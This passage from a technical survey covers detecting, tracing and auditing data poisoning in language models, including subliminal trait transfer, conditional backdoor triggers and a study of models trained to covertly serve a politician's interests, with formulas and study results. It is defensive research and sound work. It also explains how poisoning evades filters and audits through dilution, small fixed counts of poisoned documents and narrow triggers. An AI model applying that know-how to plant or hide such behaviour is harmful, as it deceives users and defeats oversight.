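Li describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. It doesn't need the trigger or the attacker's prompt, but it assumes that each important poisoned sample has a strong influence, and that this influence comes from something in the text that remains when the meaning is reversed. Both assumptions are reasonable for a fixed trigger phrase.

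The supplier's answers probably fit neither. If the preference for Company A is spread thinly over 10,000 answers, no single answer needs to have much influence. It is also unclear what reversing the meaning would do, since putting "Not:" before a question about household budgets doesn't turn a preference for Company A into its opposite.

Choosing the test questions is also difficult. A training sample's influence is measured by its effect on the model's answers to those questions, so the lab would need some idea of the attacker's aim to choose good questions.

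Hadley and Gultepe tried a measure that doesn't need test questions. They averaged the gradients that a set of number lists produces in the original model, which shows the direction in which training would first push it. When the lists came from a teacher with a steering vector, this average correlated with the vector, but the model's activations on the lists did not. A lab could compute the average gradient without knowing what to look for, but Hadley and Gultepe recognised the signal by comparing it with a vector they already had. Without that vector, the lab would have to compare the gradient with many candidate directions, so it would still need a list of suspects.

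Madl tested a similar measure called coverage, the cosine similarity between a student's first training step and the weight change that gave the teacher its trait. In a small image classifier, coverage predicted almost perfectly whether a trait would transfer (AUC 0.997). It requires the teacher's weights from before and after it acquired the trait, so it isn't blind either. It was also unreliable in pretrained language models, where Madl found no dependable way to predict transfer before training for any of the naturally occurring cases tested.

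### Why every blind filter needs an assumption

All the filters described so far fail when the attack doesn't match what they look for. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this is unavoidable. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. Every altered picture was still correctly labelled, and a dataset could contain cats in hats for innocent reasons.

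An attacker may not have to alter the training data. In the original ImageNet, tennis balls are so closely associated with one label that adding a ball to another picture can change a model's answer. Whether the ball counts as a backdoor or an ordinary feature depends on who uses it and why, which can't be determined from the pictures.

The same argument applies to text that an attacker selects rather than writes, such as the answers from Stack Exchange. Each selected pair is identical to one in the public collection, where it is harmless, so a filter that evaluates each pair separately must treat it the same way in both places. If the filter accepts 95% of the public collection, the attacker can select from that 95%.

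Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that follows from the attack's success. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the gain from adding one more such example. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset and prove that, if so, a filter can find the examples that contain it. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, so a filter would have no reason to single out the attacker's. This is a sensible assumption for a trigger that reliably changes a label. In the supplier's answers, however, the strongest feature may well be a friendly tone or a habit of writing short paragraphs.

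### A guarantee and its price

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2025) seems at first to contradict this. It proves that a successful attack can be detected, without assuming anything about how the attacker chose or altered the samples.

Their test compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on suspect data. For each input, each model produces a prediction set, which contains all the labels it considers plausible at a chosen error level $\epsilon$. A standard theorem says that such a set contains the right label with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, provided that the data is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. If the two datasets are independent and both are clean, both sets contain the right label with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^2$. They therefore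 have no label in common with probability at most

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^2,$$

which is 9.75% when $\epsilon$ is 0.05.

Suppose an attacker teaches a model to label military jets as airliners whenever the picture contains a small magenta square. For a jet with the square, the clean model's set might contain only "military jet", while the poisoned model's set might contain only "airliner". The sets don't overlap, which would be rare without an attack, so the test raises an alarm.

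The theorem depends heavily on its definition of an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective when the poisoned model's set contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's set excludes it. These sets cannot overlap, so the definition guarantees that the test will flag the attack. An attack can work fairly well without meeting this standard. At the lowest poison rate they tried on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the trigger produced the attacker's label 69% of the time, yet the test missed 48% of pictures with the trigger. At the highest rate, the trigger always worked, and the test missed 1.2% of pictures with the trigger and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones.

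The guarantee thus replaces an assumption about the attacker's method with assumptions about the attack's effect and the lab's resources. The lab needs a dataset it knows is clean and a task with a fixed set of labels. A lab that had bought labelled data from the same supplier for years, and trusted the older deliveries, might come close to these conditions. The theorem does not cover 10,000 freely written answers from a new supplier, and the experiments tested only images.

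### Knowing the aim is different from holding the prompt

A reviewer who knows both the aim and the method finds almost nothing because they look for visible meaning, such as praise for Company A or an argument that happens to suit it. A likelihood score with the attacker's prompt can often identify a single poisoned answer because it adds up small changes in the probability of every word, including words that have nothing to do with the company.

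Suppose the prompt raises the chance that the model writes "buy" rather than "purchase" from 20% to 22%, and that each of the 10,000 answers contains one such choice. Every "buy" adds $\log(0.22/0.20)$, or 0.095, to the log-likelihood ratio, and every "purchase" subtracts 0.025. If the model had the prompt, the average gain is only 0.0012 per answer, but the total over all 10,000 is about 12. That corresponds to odds of roughly 200,000 to 1 if the choices are independent and the two probabilities are exact.

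Someone who knows only that the data favours Company A has no reason to count the word "buy". Even if they counted it, they would need to know that 20% is normal for this model and 22% is normal with the prompt. They would have to run the generating model to get those numbers, because reading the prompt doesn't reveal them. This is consistent with the poor results of Amram's prompted classifiers. Amram's base-model method falls between knowing the aim and having the prompt, since it starts from a description of the aim but uses it to compute probabilities.

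A model can also learn these small shifts from labelled examples. Draganov and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to sort single samples into five classes, clean or one of four known aims. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then kept only the samples it classified as clean. This stopped one of the four preferences, but the other three still appeared in 34% to 56% of the trained model's replies. The lab could not build even this classifier, because it has no samples it knows to be poisoned.

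### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have scored the same poisoned samples both with the attacker's prompt and with a blind filter, so any estimate of how much detection the lab loses without the prompt has to compare separate experiments. The 30% from Draganov and colleagues and Amram's AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 come from different models, prompts and kinds of answer. Some of the answers Draganov and colleagues used are only a few words long, which leaves little for any method to measure.

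The experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closest, since it compared the true prompt with guesses from a chat model that had read samples from the same number lists. But they measured how well each prompt fitted a whole dataset, so the results don't show how many individual lists a filter would catch. Shah and colleagues did score individual lists, both with a prompt and with a vector representing the trait's meaning. Only the prompt-based score predicted which lists would pass the trait on.

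Amram's answers would make a good test set for comparing filters directly, because the generating model's scores already show how much signal the answers contain. Researchers could run word counts, outlier detection, an uninformed reviewer and an influence-based filter on the same answers, and compare how many poisoned answers each catches at the same false-alarm rate. They would have to repeat the test with different shares of clean answers, since several of these filters rely on most of the answers being clean.

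## Working back from a trained model

Suppose the lab accepts the 10,000 answers, mixes them into a much larger training set and releases a model. Weeks later, a purchasing manager complains that the model keeps recommending Company A. The lab now has an example of the harm, which it doesn't have when it uses a filter or a prompt search. It can work back to the data from that behaviour or from the weights that produce it.

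### From one failure to a set of samples

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first tool for tracing poison in this way. The tool starts from a single failure, such as a picture that the model mislabels because it contains a small yellow square. The investigator needs the model and all its training data, but doesn't need to know what kind of attack took place.

The tool examines samples in groups because a poisoned sample usually does little by itself. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, which estimate the effect of one sample at a time. On a small image model, these reached less than 69% precision and recall. On a large one, the computation was still unfinished after 15 days on four graphics chips. Their own method works as follows:

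1. For each training sample, compute how the weights would start to move if the model had to forget it. Forgetting here means giving every label the same probability for that sample.
2. Split the samples into two clusters according to these movements.
3. Make the model forget one cluster and look at the failure again. If the failure is still at least as likely, discard the cluster as innocent.
4. Repeat with the remaining samples until no cluster can be split or discarded.

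Let $x_a$ be the input that failed, $y_a$ the wrong label, $F$ the model and $F^-$ the model after it has forgotten a cluster. The cluster counts as innocent if

$$\ell(F^-(x_a), y_a) \le \ell(F(x_a), y_a),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the wrong label. In the yellow-square attack, the average loss was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the attacker's label. After the model forgot an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, because poison made up more of what was left. After it forgot a poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%.

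Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Shan and colleagues wanted high precision because a false alarm could lead to a false accusation. Many of the poisoned samples they missed had hardly contributed to the attack. In a test with a pair of glasses as the trigger, leaving out the missed samples lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned samples lowered it by 1.02%.

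Attackers who knew the method couldn't easily evade it. In one experiment, they altered their samples to resemble clean ones more closely. By the time the attack's success rate had fallen to 28%, the tool's precision was still 95.9%.

These results come from image and malware classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls at most half of the training data. That is probably true here, since the delivery is a small part of the lab's training set. But the tool only returns a list of samples, so the lab would still need records of where each one came from.

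### Tracing text and code

For language models, tracing works best when the poisoned text resembles the harmful output it causes. *Beware What You Autocomplete* describes CodeTracer, which starts from one malicious suggestion by a coding assistant. CodeTracer uses a chat model to describe the unsafe behaviour in a structured form, retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and uses the chat model again to check whether each file contains the same unsafe logic.

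CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw. Poison Forensics, which had succeeded with images, missed between 17% and 89% on the same code models. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. Because the dataset contained only 20 poisoned files, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean.

CodeTracer would probably not help with the purchasing manager's complaint. The model's reply recommends Company A, but none of the supplier's answers do, so a search for similar text would find other documents. CodeTracer also relies on honest reports. A competitor of Company A could invent a complaint, and the lab might then treat harmless files that resembled it as poisoned.

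Training-data attribution, the general search for the samples behind a model's behaviour, doesn't require such a resemblance. Most methods compare gradients, as influence functions do. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, noticed that these comparisons favour samples the model predicts badly, because those samples have large gradients. They can therefore miss a poisoned sample that the model has learned well. Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction ignores the gradients' size and compares only their directions. In tests that included text, it often found every malicious sample with no false alarms.

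They also used it to look for an attack before anyone had reported one. If an attacker can add only a few samples, each must strongly influence the target, so an input with an unusual number of highly influential training samples is suspicious. The lab could check its model's answers to purchasing questions this way, but it would miss an attack that used 10,000 samples with only a slight influence each.

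Attribution becomes less reliable when the training set is a large general corpus. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested it on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To confirm that a model learned a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, from the sentences that had it, they trained one model with those sentences and one with all of them removed. They then checked whether three attribution methods ranked those sentences as influential. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property.

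Earlier work on larger models had found something similar. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Another 2025 study found that keyword search was better than an influence method at finding passages that state a fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows as models grow. It also cites a benchmark on which no attribution method was best at every task.

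This gap may matter less for tracing poison than for tracing facts, because the lab wants the texts that caused the preference, whether or not they mention Company A. However, if an influential text is an answer about household budgets, the lab can't confirm by reading it that it contributed to the preference.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows that attribution can seem to work when it has mostly identified the stage of training at which a behaviour was planted. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from the rewards they receive. Nautiyal planted a behaviour by giving extra reward to some attempts that answered the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Gradient methods picked out the rewarded attempts four to five times as well as chance, but ranking attempts by gradient size, without reference to the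 behaviour, did at least as well in two of three training runs. Comparisons between individual attempts were also unstable. On one trained model, an attribution method had an AUC of 0.62 with one batch of new attempts and 0.53 with the next.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) says part of the difficulty comes from the huge number of parameters in modern models, and uses gradients of the model's internal representations instead. For now, the lab could use attribution to list samples worth testing, but shouldn't treat a high rank as proof.

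### Several students of one teacher

The methods so far start from a known or suspected failure. STIFLE, which Egan and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for a hidden trait in a model's weights by comparing several students of the same teacher, and investigators don't need to know what the trait is.

Suppose the supplier's chat model has written datasets for several different tasks. The lab trains a fresh copy of one base model on each dataset $j$ and subtracts the starting weights from the final ones to get an update $\Delta_j$. If the chat model had the same hidden preference while writing every dataset, each update should contain about the same amount of it. The skills learned should vary more between updates, since writing code and summarising news require different skills.

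Averaging the updates removes much of what is specific to one task, but shared skills remain and are usually larger than the trait. STIFLE therefore also measures how much the updates vary in each direction. For $m$ datasets, the mean $\bar\Delta$ and the scatter matrix $S$ are

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^{\top},$$

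and the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ in effect divides the mean in each direction by its variance. An invented example with one trait and one skill, at right angles to each other, shows the effect:

| Dataset | Trait in the update | Skill in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0.9 | 2 |
| Lists of names | 1.1 | 2 |
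| Code | 0.9 | 8 |
| News summaries | 1.1 | 8 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 9 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 0.56 |

The skill is five times as large as the trait in the mean update, but after the division the trait is 180 times as large as the skill.

Egan and colleagues prove that the method finds the trait under three assumptions:

1. The trait is present in every update with the same sign, and its strength varies much less, relative to its average, than that of any shared skill.
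2. The strength of the trait is unrelated to the strength of any skill across the datasets, as it should be if the tasks don't require the trait.
3. The datasets are varied enough that the task-specific parts of the updates cancel when averaged. The trait and the skills must also vary at least a little, and independently of the task-specific parts.

The error bound depends on a quantity they call inconsistency. For a direction $v$, it is the variance of the updates along $v$ divided by the square of their mean:

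$$\rho(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar c(v)^2}$$

Let $\rho_{\text{trait}}$ be the highest inconsistency the trait can have and $\rho_{\text{skill}}$ the lowest that any skill can have. If $u$ is the true direction of the trait, the share of the estimate that points elsewhere satisfies

$$\lVert (I - uu^{\top})\hat u \rVert^2 \le \left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2 + O(\varepsilon),$$

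where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the second and third assumptions are from holding exactly. In the example, the inconsistencies are 0.01 and 0.36, so the bound is about 0.0008. Without the division, the skill would account for 25/26 of the squared length of the mean update, or 96%.

The proof follows from the definition of inconsistency. Each direction's mean divided by its variance equals $1/(\rho\,\bar c)$. The trait therefore outweighs a skill by a factor of

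$$R = \frac{\rho_{\text{skill}}\;\bar c_{\text{skill}}}{\rho_{\text{trait}}\;\bar c_{\text{trait}}}.$$

When the skill has the larger mean, $R$ is at least $\rho_{\text{skill}}/\rho_{\text{trait}}$, and the misdirected share is at most $1/R^2$. This holds even when the trait and the skill aren't at right angles. If the trait has a much larger mean than the skills, averaging alone nearly recovers the trait.

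### What STIFLE recovered, and what it needs to know

To test the method, Egan and colleagues needed more tasks through which a teacher model could pass a preference to its students. They took three tasks from the original work on subliminal learning (number lists, code and maths reasoning) and added seven. Five of the new tasks involved continuing lists of colours, personal names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals, and the other two involved answering common-sense questions and summarising news. The rest of the set-up was the usual one, with nine animals, copies of one Qwen model as teacher and students, and up to 10,000 examples per task.

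Animal preferences passed through all seven new tasks, but unevenly. Lists of names strongly transmitted preferences for all nine animals. News summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost every time but never transmitted one for giraffes.

For each task in turn, the researchers computed $\hat u$ from the other nine and used it to edit the student they had left out:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle \Delta, \hat u \rangle\, \hat u$$

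At $\alpha = 0$ the student is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ its update has no component along $\hat u$. For some value in between, the preference disappeared while performance on the task held up, although there was no suitable measure of performance for code. This is good evidence that the direction carried the preference, because the edited student was not used to find it.

Larger values of $\alpha$ revealed the trait. Between about 5 and 8, the students mentioned the animal even when asked for the capital of France. Above that range, they produced nonsense. The students also named the animal when asked which one they liked least, so this test may reveal what a trait is about without showing whether the model is for or against it. If "Company A" appeared in answers to unrelated questions, the lab would still have to find out whether its model praised or disparaged the firm.

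With STIFLE, the investigator therefore doesn't need to know the trait, but does need to know which datasets came from the same teacher. In these experiments, the teacher also had the same prompt every time. A lab can't safely assume that datasets bought from one supplier share a source, because the supplier may resell work from several firms. If only one of those firms added the trait, it will be strong in some updates and absent from others, which violates the first assumption.

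The lab in this case has only one delivery. It could divide the answers by topic, but answers about budgets and leases require much the same skills. A habit of writing short, friendly paragraphs would also be about as consistent as a preference for Company A, so STIFLE might find the habit instead. The lab also doesn't know which model wrote the answers, so its student models might not pick up the preference at all.

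Egan and colleagues point out that STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, because with nine updates and about 20 million adjustable weights there is practically always a direction in which all nine agree. They therefore describe it as a screening tool. They also leave open whether it works for a preference that appears only under certain conditions, which is how an attacker would probably hide one from testers.

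### Questioning the model

Ordinary testing easily misses such conditional behaviour. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model agrees with a user's wrong answer only if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", a phrase a tester would have to guess.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much knowing what to look for helps an auditor. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to covertly serve one politician's interests, but only under narrow conditions. The auditors could talk to the models but couldn't inspect their weights. They used five techniques, including asking about the loyalty directly, writing the start of the model's reply, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

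The table shows the percentage of responses that revealed the loyalty, out of 150 for each model at each level of knowledge. Lamerton and Roger checked every apparent detection by hand.

| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2: also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
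| Level 3: level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: level 2, plus the beneficiary's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Level 5: all of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Without the beneficiary's name, the auditors found nothing, even when they knew the condition that activated the loyalty. With the name but not the condition, the best technique on any of these models succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because a response counted only if it revealed a loyalty to this particular politician. That is easier when the auditor has already supplied the name. Supplying the name didn't produce false detections, though, since the original Qwen models scored 0% at every level.

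An automated auditor, which held longer conversations, got the loyal behaviour from the three trained models in 40–50% of 20 attempts at level 5. But it also got loyal-looking replies from the smallest untrained model in 70% of attempts. The lab would therefore have to ask the same questions of a model it knows is clean.

Comparing several names also helps. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditors of the 7-billion-parameter model everything at level 5, the five techniques detected the loyalty in 18% of responses with the right politician's name and in 4–8% with the names of four others. The lab could likewise compare Company A with its competitors. Testing a long list of firms and conditions would soon become expensive, because each combination needs many conversations.

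Reading the training data was more productive than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was on a scale of 1 to 5. They then checked how many of those rated 5 were poisoned:

| Share of poison in the mixture | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
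|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are small, so the precision estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 92% for 5 out of 7, and 6% to 79% for 1 out of 3. The counts also don't show how much poison the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture would contain about 12 poisoned ones on average, but Lamerton and Roger don't report how many their sample contained or what ratings the other poisoned conversations received.

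The monitor's task was also easier than the lab staff's would be, because the poisoned conversations openly showed the harmful behaviour. Lamerton and Roger warn that subliminal methods could produce training data that such a monitor wouldn't flag.

### Removing the data and training again

The most direct way to test whether particular data caused a model's behaviour is to remove that data, train again and see whether the behaviour goes away. Nautiyal did this in an earlier version of the "frobnitz" experiment. Retraining without the attempts that had received extra reward reduced the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts at random made no difference in any run. Nautiyal could therefore show that the attempts with extra reward had strengthened the behaviour, even though the gradient methods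 couldn't reliably identify individual attempts.

Other studies have checked their tracing results by retraining. When the code models were retrained without the files CodeTracer had flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) estimated how each of 200 training examples affected a model's tendency to refuse requests. Leaving out examples that mainly affected something unintended raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

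The lab could train one model on all its data, one without the supplier's answers, and one without 10,000 comparable answers from elsewhere. It would ask all three the purchasing manager's question and many similar ones. If only the second model didn't favour Company A, the supplier's answers would be the likely cause. The lab should repeat each run several times, because chance can have a large effect. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If retraining the whole model costs too much and the lab used the answers in the last stage of training, it could repeat only that stage.

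A negative result is harder to interpret. If two deliveries each contain enough poison to create the preference, removing either one may change nothing, and the lab could wrongly clear both. It would also have to test removing them together. The preference may also fail to appear under the lab's own training recipe even though the data is poisoned. The Llama students, for example, did not show the preference, but SALVE could still recover the animal from their data.

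A likelihood score can show that the supplier's answers fit a prompt to favour Company A, but it can't replace this experiment, because the lab's model might have learned its preference from news articles or another supplier's data. Retraining can separate these explanations without the attacker's prompt, though it can't distinguish a deliberate attack from a forgotten advertising instruction.

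## How many samples are needed, and how often innocent text is flagged

Retraining is expensive, so a lab would usually use a score to decide whether to do it. Scores for single texts are weak evidence. In a comparison of owl lists with train lists using Amram's base model, the AUC was 0.62 for one list, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.96 for thirty. Simple arithmetic explains most of this gain and shows when a lab can't expect it.

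### How weak evidence adds up

Assume that the scores of clean and poisoned texts both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and let $d$ be the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The AUC for one text is then

$$\text{AUC}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.43. If the lab adds up $k$ independent scores, the distance between the averages grows $k$ times but the random spread grows only $\sqrt{k}$ times, so the separation becomes $d\sqrt{k}$. With 30 texts it is 2.37 standard deviations, which predicts an AUC of 0.95.

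The same formula predicts most of Amram's other results for the base model:

| Prompts compared | Material | AUC, one text | Predicted for 30 | Measured for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls / trains | Number lists | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Secret harm / no hidden prompt | Prose | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Secret harm / secret friendship | Prose | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Owls / eagles | Number lists | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
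| Owls / no hidden prompt | Number lists | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Owls / eagles | Prose | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The last row is the only poor fit, and its measured value is uncertain by ±0.07. Small differences in the single-text AUC greatly change how many texts the lab needs. To reach an AUC of 0.95, it needs about 30 texts if the single-text AUC is 0.62, but about 270 if it is 0.54.

An AUC of 0.95 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text should be judged by how much they catch when the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%, and finds that most earlier tests did badly by this standard. If the lab allows one false alarm per 1,000 clean groups, the normal model predicts that it will catch only 23% of poisoned groups of 30 texts, but 89%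 of groups of 100.

All of this assumes independent scores. Amram's groups come close, since each contains answers to different questions. But a supplier's house style could push all of its scores the same way. If the scores within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ texts are worth only

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, thirty texts are worth about twelve, and even 10,000 are worth just under twenty.

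Work on identifying training data shows that pooling texts is useful but can mislead. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found the signal from single texts close to random, so it combines several weak signals over a whole dataset in one statistical test. *Excess Separability* (2026) also treats the problem as much easier for sets than for single texts, but cites a warning that when the texts inside and outside the training data came from different periods, a classifier could separate them without using the model. A pooled test picks up any consistent difference, so the lab should compare the supplier's answers with clean answers to the same questions from about the same time.

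### When only part of a group is poisoned

Amram's thirty texts always shared a generator, and the calculation depends on that. If only a share $p$ of a group is poisoned, the average score shifts by $pd$ instead of $d$, and the separation falls to $pd\sqrt{k}$. To get back to the separation that thirty fully poisoned texts give, the lab needs

$$k \approx \frac{30}{p^2}$$

texts. That is 3,000 if 10% of them are poisoned, and 300,000 if 1% are. With 10,000 answers, the lab could go down to a share of about 5.5%, or 550 poisoned answers.

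These figures still depend on scores being normal and independent, and they leave out the slightly wider spread of a mixed group, which adds less than 2% to the variance at a share of 10%. They also depend on the lab knowing exactly how clean answers score on average, which is the assumption most likely to fail. At a share of 1%, the shift is about 0.004 standard deviations, and a slightly different mix of questions could produce the same shift.

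When the signal in each text is weak, no test does much better than adding up the scores. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) gives conditions under which clean and mixed groups become impossible to tell apart. One is that the number of texts times $p^2$, where $p$ is the share of poisoned texts, multiplied by a measure of how much a poisoned text differs from a clean one, approaches zero. Every test of weak signals, including the likelihood ratio, therefore needs a number of texts that grows as $1/p^2$.

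When the signal is strong, a few poisoned texts can stand out on their own. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a test for this case. The test counts the scores above each of many thresholds and finds the largest excess over the count expected from clean data.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers are poisoned, and the lab counts scores more than three standard deviations above the clean average. About 13 clean answers should exceed that threshold by chance. With the real prompt and the real model, Amram's AUC for secret harm against no hidden prompt was 0.97 per answer, a separation of 2.66 standard deviations. At that separation, about 37 poisoned answers would also exceed the threshold, an excess that would be easy to notice. With the base model's separation of 0.43, the poisoned answers would add only about 0.5 to the expected count.

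### Dilution costs the attacker less than the investigator

If $m$ of $n$ texts are poisoned, the separation is $md/\sqrt{n}$. Adding clean text therefore always makes the group harder to recognise, but doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 260 billion tokens and found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data had little effect.

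For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the corpus held around 155 million clean documents. If the poison had been as subtle as Amram's, pooling the whole corpus would have given a separation of 0.009 standard deviations, which is too small to be useful. In the actual experiment, each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so a filter might have caught it without pooling.

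Lamerton and Roger saw a similar pattern with the secret loyalty they planted in a model. They cut the share of poison from 12.5% to 3.125% by adding ordinary conversations, but kept the number of times the model trained on poisoned samples at about 48,000. The loyalty appeared in 61.5% of relevant test conversations at the highest share and 55.5% at the lowest, a difference within the margin of error.

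Dilution can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. They attribute this to the student being unable to tell from the poisoned lists alone whether the name or the task calls for German, while the ordinary lists rule out the task.

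By the formula above, the same dilution would cut an investigator's separation by a factor of 4.6. Testing a suspicious group of answers by training a model on that group alone would also be unreliable, because the lab might see no effect and put the answers back among the clean ones that activate them. However, the effect needs a trigger that the clean data lacks. When Clarke and colleagues removed the name Michael from the poisoned lists, the effect disappeared.

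### How many flags are right

Instead of asking whether a group contains poison, the lab may want to know which texts to delete. It then has to consider the base rate, the share of all texts that are poisoned. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $R$ the share of poisoned texts that a threshold catches and $F$ the share of clean texts it flags. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

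Suppose that one text in 1,000 is poisoned and the lab uses a score with an AUC of 0.62. If it sets the threshold to catch half of the poisoned texts, it also flags a third of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 texts, it would catch 50 of the 100 poisoned ones and flag about 33,300 clean ones, so only about one in 670 flagged texts would be poisoned. Deleting everything flagged would remove a third of the dataset and leave half of the poisoned texts in place.

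Even with the attacker's real prompt, only about one in nine flags would be correct when the lab tests single texts. With an AUC of 0.97 and a threshold that again catches half of the poisoned texts, the lab would flag 50 poisoned texts and about 390 clean ones.

Flagging whole groups is more accurate, provided each group is entirely clean or entirely poisoned. If one group in 1,000 is poisoned and the lab catches half of the poisoned groups, about one flag in 19 is correct when the base model scores groups of 30. With groups of 100, about 98% of flags would be correct if scores followed a normal distribution, but this estimate depends on the distribution's far tail, where real scores are most likely to deviate from it.

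### The cost of a long suspect list

A lab with no particular suspect might test every firm in the industry. If it tests 1,000 innocent firms, each with a 1% chance of a false match, it should expect ten false matches. The chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000 if the tests are independent. Forensic scientists face the same problem when they search DNA databases. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* multiplies the error rate of one comparison by the number of comparisons to get the expected number of false matches, and sets the threshold for a match according to how many false matches investigators can accept.

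The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match to at most 1%, the lab would test each of the 1,000 firms at 0.001%. This works even when the tests are related, as they would be for similar firms. The threshold rises from 2.33 to 4.26 standard deviations, so catching the guilty firm half the time takes about 97 fully poisoned texts instead of 29. Testing 1,000 firms instead of one takes only about 3.4 times as much text, provided the guilty firm is among them.

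A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of matches that are false. For each test, the lab calculates how often an innocent text or group would score at least as high, then ranks these rates from smallest to largest. If it does $m$ tests and accepts a false share of $q$, it finds the last rate that is no larger than its rank times $q/m$, and flags everything up to and including that point. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) applies this kind of control to tests of whether texts were in a training set. The milder correction suits a lab that is cleaning data and can accept losing a few innocent groups. The stricter correction is safer for naming a culprit, because an accusation could rest entirely on one false match.

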